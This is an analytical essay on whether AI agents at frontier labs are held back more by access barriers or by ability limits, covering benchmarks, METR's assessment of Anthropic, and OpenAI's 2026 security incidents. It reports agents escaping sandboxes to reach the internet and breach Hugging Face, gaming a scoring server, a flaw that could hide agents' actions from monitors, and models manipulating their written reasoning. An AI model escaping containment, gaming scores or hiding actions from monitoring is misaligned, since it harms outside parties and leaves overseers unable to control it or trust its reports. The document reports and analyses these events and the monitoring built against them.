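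Research progress would rise by less than productivity. Redwood Research uses Tadepalli's formula, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55, and assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If employees really worked four times as fast, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55), and overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If they worked 1.55 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

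Anthropic observed a fourfold gain but estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research puts the requirement at about fivefold. Either Anthropic is much more pessimistic about what extra labor can achieve, or it did not think its staff were really working four times as fast. The second explanation seems more likely, since METR's and Cotra's estimates are also far below fortyfold.

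METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which makes a large speedup more plausible. Redwood Research's formula implies that AI made staff about 3.8 times as fast if it caused 80% of the increase, or about 2.6 times as fast if it caused half. These figures are for a later period with stronger models, so they don't show that the March estimate was right when staff gave it.

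OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, a question that makes it harder to exaggerate the agents' value. The median answer was 40%. If a team of ten would be equally productive with six people and the agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. A fourfold gain would justify giving up 75% of the team. The comparison is rough, because respondents may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues, or may have assumed that their team could still use older agents if it refused the trade.

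## Tests and outside reviews that separate access from ability

Staff often can't tell whether a bad result came from the agent's mistake or from something it couldn't access. A controlled test can help by giving the agent the machine, data, time and instructions that a task requires. Anything the agent still gets wrong is due to a limit in its ability. If the same agent can do the task in the test but not inside a company, a barrier at the company is probably the cause.

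When the tasks match, comparing agents' failure rates at work and in a test with full access shows how much of the shortfall comes from barriers. If agents fail 60% of a set of tasks at work but only 20% of the same tasks in the test, barriers account for 40 of the 60 points, or two-thirds of the failures. In practice the tasks rarely match, because test tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and much of the work in a lab has neither. An agent may therefore do better in a test simply because the task is easier.

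### RE-Bench

The standard example of such a test is RE-Bench, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released in November 2024. Each of its seven environments has one machine-learning engineering problem, such as making a program for AI chips run faster. People and agents get the same chips and the same starting solution, and a program scores their work. Nobody has to request an account or wait for a reviewer, so a difference in score reflects how each side uses the same resources.

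Wijk and colleagues, who built RE-Bench, found that the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, people scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could not use extra time as well as people could, so a lab that gave them more machine time would have gained fairly little.

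Later models have come close to the test's maximum score. On its *RE-Bench* page, Stanford AIMS Lab counts each run in METR's logs as a success or a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. When a model passes almost everything, the test no longer shows where its ability ends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has moved on to other tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of problems in conceptual reasoning.

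### An agent's attempt at two unpublished papers

Each RE-Bench task specifies what the agent should improve, but researchers also have to choose what to test and notice when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, realistic tasks. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent could not look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

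The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model use, separate credits for AI chips, full control of a Linux machine, access to the open web, and five days to work. An agent could check its spending and the time left, start subagents, and get reviews of its draft from a subagent and three outside AI tools. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets large enough for a serious answer. People also set up the repository and supplied credentials. After the runs began, they fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline to six days, and asked for a more readable draft.

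The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and, in one case, repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the team shared any results, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Both papers failed as research. The original authors graded them as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours remaining, then wrote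 a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

More access would probably not have saved either paper. Both agents left over half of their model budget unspent, so the budget wasn't what held them back. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including the hand-picked data, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also ignored explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit. A colleague with the same reviews would have had the same warning, so by the usual test this is an ability limit.

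The team also changed some of the conditions around the model after pilot runs with its reasoning switched off. For the main runs, the team switched reasoning on, revised the software around the model and told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring. The literature reviews and the writing improved, but the agents still committed to weak approaches too early. The team then repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw much the same failures. That agent did run out of money. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. A larger budget might have helped, although a careful researcher would have kept more in reserve.

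Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The study discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed. The human authors had spent months on their questions, had much more computing time, and could talk to each other. Two-thirds of the collaborators thought that the software around the model might explain a failed run, and the repeat in Codex only partly addresses that concern.

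The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research, so agents inside Anthropic may be better researchers than the ones the team tested. But newer public models still have trouble with ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

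An ability limit can also look like missing access. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first CRUX test, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. The agent needed help once, when it forgot where some credentials were. Someone reading only the error message might have concluded that it lacked permission.

### Nine agents and a safety problem with a score

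In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with a very different outcome. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one in the CRUX study, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The question is how much of the stronger model's ability survives a poor teacher. Anthropic measured this as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

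If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with perfect training, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic's agents reached 0.97 over five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. If the researchers each worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours in total, so the agents had about seven times as long. The extra hours may explain some of the agents' lead, but the low cost of those hours is also an advantage of using agents.

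People had chosen the problem, the two models, the data and the measure of success in advance. According to The Decoder, each agent had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, a server that scored its attempts, and a deliberately vague starting direction. The directions differed, which kept the agents from all trying the same thing. The $18,000 does not include the time people spent on this preparation.

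The scoring server probably explains much of the contrast with CRUX. An agent with a score can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work, so it needs less judgment about which ideas are good. Scoring can also lead agents to cheat. Anthropic says in its technical report that the agents found unexpected ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

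The lack of a score for measuring success is hard to classify as either a barrier or an ability limit. Building a score changes the workflow but not the model, which suggests a barrier. But human researchers often work without a score, so an agent that can't do the same has an ability limit. The lab can still work around this limit wherever someone can define success precisely enough.

The gain also failed to carry over to Anthropic's real training, where the results "vanished in production", according to The Decoder's headline. No permission or approval requirement caused this failure, although success in a test followed by failure at work can look like a sign of a barrier. A method that agents have tuned to two small models and one dataset may not work elsewhere.

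A follow-up experiment had better results on this point. Anthropic gave its automated researcher ten failures of model behavior to fix. The researcher improved the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on benchmarks Anthropic held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 people in the comparison had at most eight hours each, so the experiment is better evidence of what agents can do with plenty of time than of how they compare with people on equal terms.

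### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests like these leave out the company's queues, rules and approvals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how fast a lab improves its models with all of these in place. The result reflects both ability and access and can't separate them, but it does put an upper bound on how much the barriers could be slowing the lab down.

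METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, though it could refuse individual requests. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free model access from the companies it evaluates.

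The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. It found that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models had raised this figure from about 1.7.

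The published confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. One possible reason is that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster. Most of the METR team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

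Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share is a subjective estimate.

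Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at approval queues, access to data, chips or something else. They also can't tell whether there was no bottleneck or Anthropic had found a way around one.

The redactions cover much more than bottlenecks. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Competitors would want to know which steps slow a lab down and how it sped them up, so the most useful evidence about barriers is among the least likely to become public.

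METR kept some protection against misuse of this arrangement. It controlled its own conclusions, could say where a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could not use a redaction to make an unfavorable verdict favorable. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another careful group might have read it differently, and outsiders have no way to find out. Cotra, who works at METR, did not see the unredacted version either.

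METR saw compute figures for several areas and may already have allowed for the growth in research compute that Tadepalli raises as an objection. If it did, the objection is weaker than it looks, but readers can't tell from the public report whether it did.

An incident from August shows how a public statement can mislead without being false. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

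METR's conclusion still deserves considerable weight, because METR had the data and no evident reason to exaggerate. On barriers, it supports only the fairly modest claim that Anthropic was probably improving its models much faster than before, despite whatever limits its agents worked under in October 2026. How fast the company would have improved them without those limits is unknown.

### How much of the shortfall comes from barriers

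RE-Bench and the CRUX study can't give a credible percentage for how much of OpenAI's agents' shortfall is due to barriers, because OpenAI's tasks are unlike those in either one. In October, the agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help, so they fell short on 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 3% of its runs on RE-Bench, where the original human attempts lasted eight hours. With that failure rate, the earlier calculation attributes 62 of the 65 points, or 95% of the shortfall, to barriers. With the CRUX study, where both main runs failed, it attributes none of the shortfall to barriers.

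In open-ended research, most of the shortfall seems to come from a lack of ability, since the CRUX agents had money, time and criticism that they failed to use. In research engineering, ability explains less and less of the shortfall. If an agent can repair rented machines and run hundreds of experiments by itself, but a similar agent in a lab can't get an experiment started, the lab should first check its permissions, documentation and approvals. These are only the presumed cause, because the lab's code may also be much harder to work with than a fresh machine.

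Claude Fable 5 has also been studied both in a controlled test and in the workplace. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. In ordinary software work, a better model seems to have made little difference. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarizes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about the weeks in June 2026 when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5. Developers went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, and merged almost as much work as before.

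A fixed delay such as human review could produce this pattern, as Amdahl's law predicts, but there are other explanations. Opus 4.8 is probably closer to Fable 5 than Opus 4.6 is, and counting merged changes misses improvements in quality. Hua's developers were also ordinary users of Claude Code, and a lab may have fewer such delays.

The value of access depends on the model, so even perfect data would not give one lasting percentage. The figures in this table are invented success rates on one set of tasks.

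| | Current access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 35% | 45% |
| Stronger model | 45% | 80% |

Full access adds 10 points for the weaker model and 35 for the stronger one. A lab that tested only the weaker model would conclude that its barriers hardly mattered, and might leave them in place when the stronger model arrived. The CRUX researchers similarly note in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some bottlenecks may be unknown today because agents are not yet good enough to run into them.

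Filling in such a table requires a trial that keeps the model fixed and changes what its agents are allowed to do. None of the studies here does this for permissions, data access or approvals inside a lab. The FrontierML benchmark varies only the agent's budget, and METR's fixed-task experiment varied the model. The CRUX team changed several things between its pilots and its main runs, including the model's reasoning, its instructions and the software around it, so even those effects are hard to tell apart. Outside researchers can't run such a trial because they don't control a lab's permissions or its internal models. A lab racing its competitors has little incentive to withhold useful access from half its staff, and if it did learn which barrier held it back most, it would probably keep that to itself.

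The trial would not be difficult to run. A lab could let half of its research teams start small training jobs without approval for a month, then switch the two halves the next month, keeping everyone on the same model throughout. It would then compare how many experiments each half finished, how many failed, and how many chip-hours the failures wasted. Each half would need its own quota of chips, because on a shared cluster extra jobs from one half would lengthen the queue for the other.

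## What happened when labs tightened access after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during internal tests of their hacking skills. In response, OpenAI changed what some of its models were allowed to do, though the models themselves stayed the same. It stopped some kinds of training and put new limits on others.

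Economists call this sort of change a natural experiment, because events alter the conditions and outsiders can compare the results before and after. This one is rough because OpenAI changed several limits in under three weeks, and no similar lab kept its limits unchanged and published the same figures for comparison.

### Eight weeks for one limit, one day for another

OpenAI was slow to act on early signs that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed this in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier finding was. They fixed part of the system and the tests resumed. A security alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation, and on July 20, about eight weeks after the first signs, OpenAI shut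 down the container service it used for training.

Containers are isolated environments in which a model can run code. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score. Many tasks involve running code, so much of this training could not continue without the container service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company also paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

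OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release for two weeks. It also quarantined the internal research model that had caused most of the damage. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI limited the use of Astra on August 7 for a different reason, since Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of tests led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when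 given only a general goal. OpenAI immediately began pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

A test result is easier to interpret than odd behavior in a log, which partly explains the difference between eight weeks and one day. OpenAI had also been planning for such a result since it first published the framework in December 2023, but it seems to have had no equally clear rule for an agent found somewhere it should not have been. The company has since been clarifying when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

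### Where the chips went

In the week after August 7, according to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These three percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and O is the allocation to all the others, then

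0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This makes O about 2.93 times A, so Astra-class models had 1/(1 + 2.93), or about a quarter, of the chips. The table sets the total before August 7 at 100.

| | Before August 7 | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

The 85% is rounded, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the true offset was between 80% and 90%, Astra's earlier share was between 24% and 27%, and the total fell by 1.4% to 3.2%.

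Of every 100 chips, about 15 were taken off Astra, and 13 of those were in use elsewhere within a week. A lab where experiments are waiting for chips can reassign free ones almost immediately, and researchers at OpenAI did report finding other uses for them. Astra lost a lot of training and experiments because of the limit, but the lab as a whole lost very little chip time.

However, the comparison starts from an unusual week. RL training had already dropped sharply after July 20, while teams reconfigured their work for the restricted container service. The total held steady in August at a level those earlier limits had reduced, so the 2% leaves out what was probably the larger loss. Astra's one-quarter share may also have been unusual. Most Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards, so some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. The figures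 also cover only the RL work that OpenAI analyzed, so they exclude any chips that moved to pretraining or to running coding agents.

Chip time is also a poor measure of research output. If an hour on Astra was worth twice as much to OpenAI as an hour on any other model, the value of the work would have fallen by about 14%, even though chip use fell by only 2%. The loss would have been much smaller if Astra's hours had gone mostly to checks that were nearly complete. OpenAI has not said what the substitute work was worth.

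The record number of experiments per active experimenter in August doesn't settle the question, because a lab that postpones its largest run and gives the chips to smaller ones can complete more experiments while learning less about the model it most wants to build. Slower, more restricted research environments could also help explain why the number had almost leveled off by November.

Using the chips elsewhere did no harm if OpenAI wanted to keep one potentially dangerous model in a secure place. But the same substitution would partly undo a government's attempt to slow AI progress by restricting the strongest models. The Next Web points out that the figures come from a company that wanted the restriction to work. A lab that resented an outside rule might move its work to a model just below the threshold. OpenAI's figures also don't show whether its competitors gained ground in those weeks.

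### Training a model and using it for research

The August figures concern limits on training Astra and experimenting on it. Limits on training mainly affect what later agents will be able to do. How much today's agents can contribute depends on whether researchers may use Astra to write code and run experiments, which these figures do not cover.

Under the August 7 rules, OpenAI paused every internal activity with Astra that fell short of the new requirements and required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including outside training and tests. But it published chip figures only for RL, so a 59.2% fall in the chips used for Astra's RL does not mean that researchers used Astra 59.2% less.

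Usage data suggest a much smaller effect. The median researcher's spending on coding agents quadrupled between mid-August and October, so any limits on agents' use did not stop rapid growth. The limits also did not keep GPT-6 Astra inside the company for long, since OpenAI began releasing it to customers in early September, less than a month later (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Spending might still have grown even faster without the limits, and a breakdown by model would show whether researchers switched away from Astra in August.

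OpenAI had some reason to treat its staff's use of coding agents differently from the tests in which the incident happened. Before July it already monitored a significant majority of that use, but not the tests. The tests also left out the instructions and software that surround a model in normal use. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The same model may therefore be much safer helping a researcher than trying to pass a difficult hacking test. However, the finding comes from one kind of test, and a researcher's agent often has access to more valuable systems.

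In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also stopped internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company later resumed both RL training and internal use. Researchers apparently lost their best tools during the pause, as Claude Code users outside the labs did when the June export-control order cut off Fable 5. Daily counts of code and experiments from the September pause would be better evidence of what the strongest agents add than any of the August figures.

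### The work of adapting

A lab can impose a limit in an afternoon but may need weeks of engineering to make work possible again under it. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. It separated riskier work from the internet so that a single breach would not be enough to reach it. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

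Changes like these can break ordinary research. If a training run loses access to the shared service it fetched software from, someone has to find another source. If an account loses a permission it rarely used, the researcher may find out only when a job fails. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. On August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs still had to be moved to the new environments. Safety and alignment work moved first, so for some weeks the limits affected which research got done as well as how much.

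Monitoring adds a burden that continues after the move. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

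OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity takes about 20% as much computing as the activity itself. If a lab's stock of chips is fixed, that leaves about 83% of them for the original work. If all of the lab's research computing were monitored, research would slow by about 8% under Tadepalli's formula for research progress (0.83^0.45 ≈ 0.92). The actual slowdown should be smaller, since much computing, such as pretraining, involves no agent to monitor.

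That is a small burden if monitoring lets a lab avoid a two-week pause. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so this probably overstates how well they would catch a new kind of incident.

Agents also helped with the repairs. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of the rebuilt environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. The agents' ability to find ways out had made the limits necessary, but it also helped OpenAI relax some of them, because human testers would presumably have needed longer to try as many attacks.

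The resulting controls still had gaps. According to BNN Bloomberg, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

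### What OpenAI had restored by November

| Limit | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of the training container service | July 20 | Service came back with added restrictions |
| Pause in RL on the newest models meant for release | After the July incident | Ended after two weeks |
| Stricter security for all work with Astra | August 7 | Many jobs still paused on August 18; public release in early September |
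| Hold on the largest planned RL run | By August 18 | Still in force on August 26 |
| Second pause in training the most capable models | September | Ended October 1 |
| No internet access while training frontier models | Announced October 23 | New standing rule |

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1, a little over ten weeks after the July shutdown. Some training had continued in between, and the second pause lasted a month at most. It is unclear whether the large run that was on hold in August resumed in October.

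Internet access was not restored with the other kinds of access. OpenAI restricted it in steps, each new one following evidence that the last had not been enough. It first tried to control the connection, then isolated riskier work more strictly, and after the September incident removed the connection from frontier training altogether. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the change as a response to a series of incidents.

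OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement "an offline world". A model can still practice using software or searching documents if its environment contains copies of them, but someone has to choose the copies and keep them up to date. The loss probably matters most for tasks that depend on recent information or on websites that change in response to a visitor.

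The rule concerns models in training, so a researcher's coding agent may still be able to look up a new paper. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, makes the same distinction. It describes containing models in sandboxes during research, and relying on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff are using them. The strictest new limits therefore apply to models still in training or testing, while agents used by staff are monitored more closely.

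### Anthropic's evaluations

In October 2026, Anthropic also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations, a decision it explained in *Investigating Unintended Model Actions*. This alone does not stop an agent from helping an Anthropic researcher, so it is weaker evidence than a ban on using agents would be. But it does reverse part of the general trend toward wider access.

The restriction makes some research harder, because some abilities are difficult to test offline. To test whether an agent can investigate an unfamiliar topic on the web, a lab has to build a convincing copy of part of the web. The agent may notice that the copy is incomplete, suspect a test and behave differently, in which case the lab learns less about what it would do at work. Less reliable tests could make a lab more reluctant to widen agents' access elsewhere.

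Anthropic has also paused evaluations and added checks before continuing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts one test, which Anthropic can repeat. OpenAI's rule gives a person time to check an alarm before pausing the activity, which makes more sense for an expensive training run but also gives an agent more time to do damage.

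Anthropic also had automated monitors read transcripts of recent evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. The precautions may still have been necessary, because monitors can miss such cases and the finding doesn't cover evaluations that ran in other environments.

### Whether barriers only fall

These cases rule out the simplest version of the argument from competition, in which labs keep removing limits because none of them can risk slowing down. OpenAI accepted delays to its most important training during a close race, and both companies removed internet access that their models previously had. The limits on Astra came while the model was becoming more useful.

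A narrower version of the argument still holds. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with people handing research over to agents, and OpenAI's researchers kept doing that through the summer and autumn. The company made it harder to train and test its strongest models, but its coding agents kept taking on more work. Much of the new oversight is also automated, and people step in only after an alarm. A lab can therefore restore limits on access without restoring the human steps that competition removed.

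This pattern fits a lab weighing the marginal gains and losses of access better than it fits a steady fall in barriers. The July incident gave OpenAI evidence that its expected losses were higher than it had assumed, and the Astra tests raised its estimate again two weeks later. Some of the harm had fallen on outsiders, but the publicity and the investigation meant that OpenAI suffered from it too. By late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Labs gave up less by tightening access where they could move the chips to other models instead of leaving them idle.

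Labs may have to tighten limits again as their models improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident with two colleagues. She told Sabin (2026), in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because a lab can strengthen its sandboxes but six months later its agents will be better at finding the holes. Cotra would prefer to train models that aren't inclined to cheat on their tests, and to have rules that apply to every lab. The September incident came only weeks after OpenAI's first round of repairs, but it was caused by a configuration error, which is a simpler failure than the one Cotra describes.

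Better monitoring could let labs relax their access limits, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that current methods will keep working. Kahn reports that Pachocki warned that a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of its intentions. The newest models can manipulate that reasoning and can complete some complex tasks without writing any. OpenAI's detectors for internal activity may partly compensate. If they don't, a lab will have to choose between accepting more risk and restricting what its agents can access.

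Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share a safety standard, but also sees a strong reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because defenders will need them against other dangerous AI systems. A lab that accepts this argument has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to end each pause as soon as it can.

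## Rules on which models lab staff may use, and when

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 were emergency measures. AI companies also have standing rules about which models their staff may use, and many of these have little to do with safety. Some protect a contract with a rival or steer staff toward the company's own product. Others ration a tool that too many people want. More recently, Anthropic has begun making staff wait before they can fully use a new model.

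### Meta and its rivals' contract terms

Meta opened rival tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT to its employees in late 2025, according to BANG Premier's *Meta lets employees use Gemini and ChatGPT*. About six months later, internal guidelines obtained by The Information set strict limits on how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks that used these tools because it feared that their output would get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

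The concern was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. It matters most in this division because its engineers are improving MetaCode, Meta's own coding assistant. Their job includes writing programming challenges for MetaCode's reinforcement learning, according to The State of AI's *Meta caps employee AI usage*. If an engineer has Claude Code write a challenge and MetaCode then trains on it, Meta has used a competitor's output to build a competing product. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid this in their terms of service.

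Meta's policy bars engineers from using AI outputs to create test tasks or to analyze code. Even with limits on one division, Claude's output could unintentionally enter MetaCode's training data if engineers elsewhere at Meta write code with Claude Code and Meta later trains MetaCode on the company's repositories.

These limits are a barrier, since Claude Code could write the challenges as soon as the contracts allowed it. For now, people or weaker models have to do the work. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reported in May that Meta was assigning engineers to label data, which may be part of the same effort. The contract terms also do the most harm to companies that are behind. Anthropic and OpenAI own their best agents, so they can use them to build their next models. Meta can use the same agents for ordinary software, but not for the work that would help it catch up.

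Meta had other reasons to cut back besides distillation. It was on track to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) describes Meta's plan for budgets and spending limits. Google had also capped Meta's use of Gemini because Google lacked the capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). If Meta's use of outside agents falls, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the contracts.

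### Amazon engineers' campaign for Claude Code

According to a news report on LexisNexis, Amazon spent about six months assessing Codex and then, in October 2025, changed its internal guidance on the tool to "Do Not Use". In November, two senior vice presidents told staff that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was the recommended tool and asked them to help improve it. Engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production work, according to Briefly's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees*.

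By February 12, 2026, about 1,500 Amazon employees had endorsed Claude Code in a single forum thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Some of the employees who criticized Amazon's policy had to sell Claude Code to the company's cloud customers. One predicted that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

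Kiro runs on Claude models, so the engineers were mostly asking for different software around a model they already had. Amazon's reasons included security and compliance, which could still apply because the software around a model determines which files it reads and where it sends them. Critics in TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* complain that Amazon imposed a broad restriction when it could have matched controls to specific risks.

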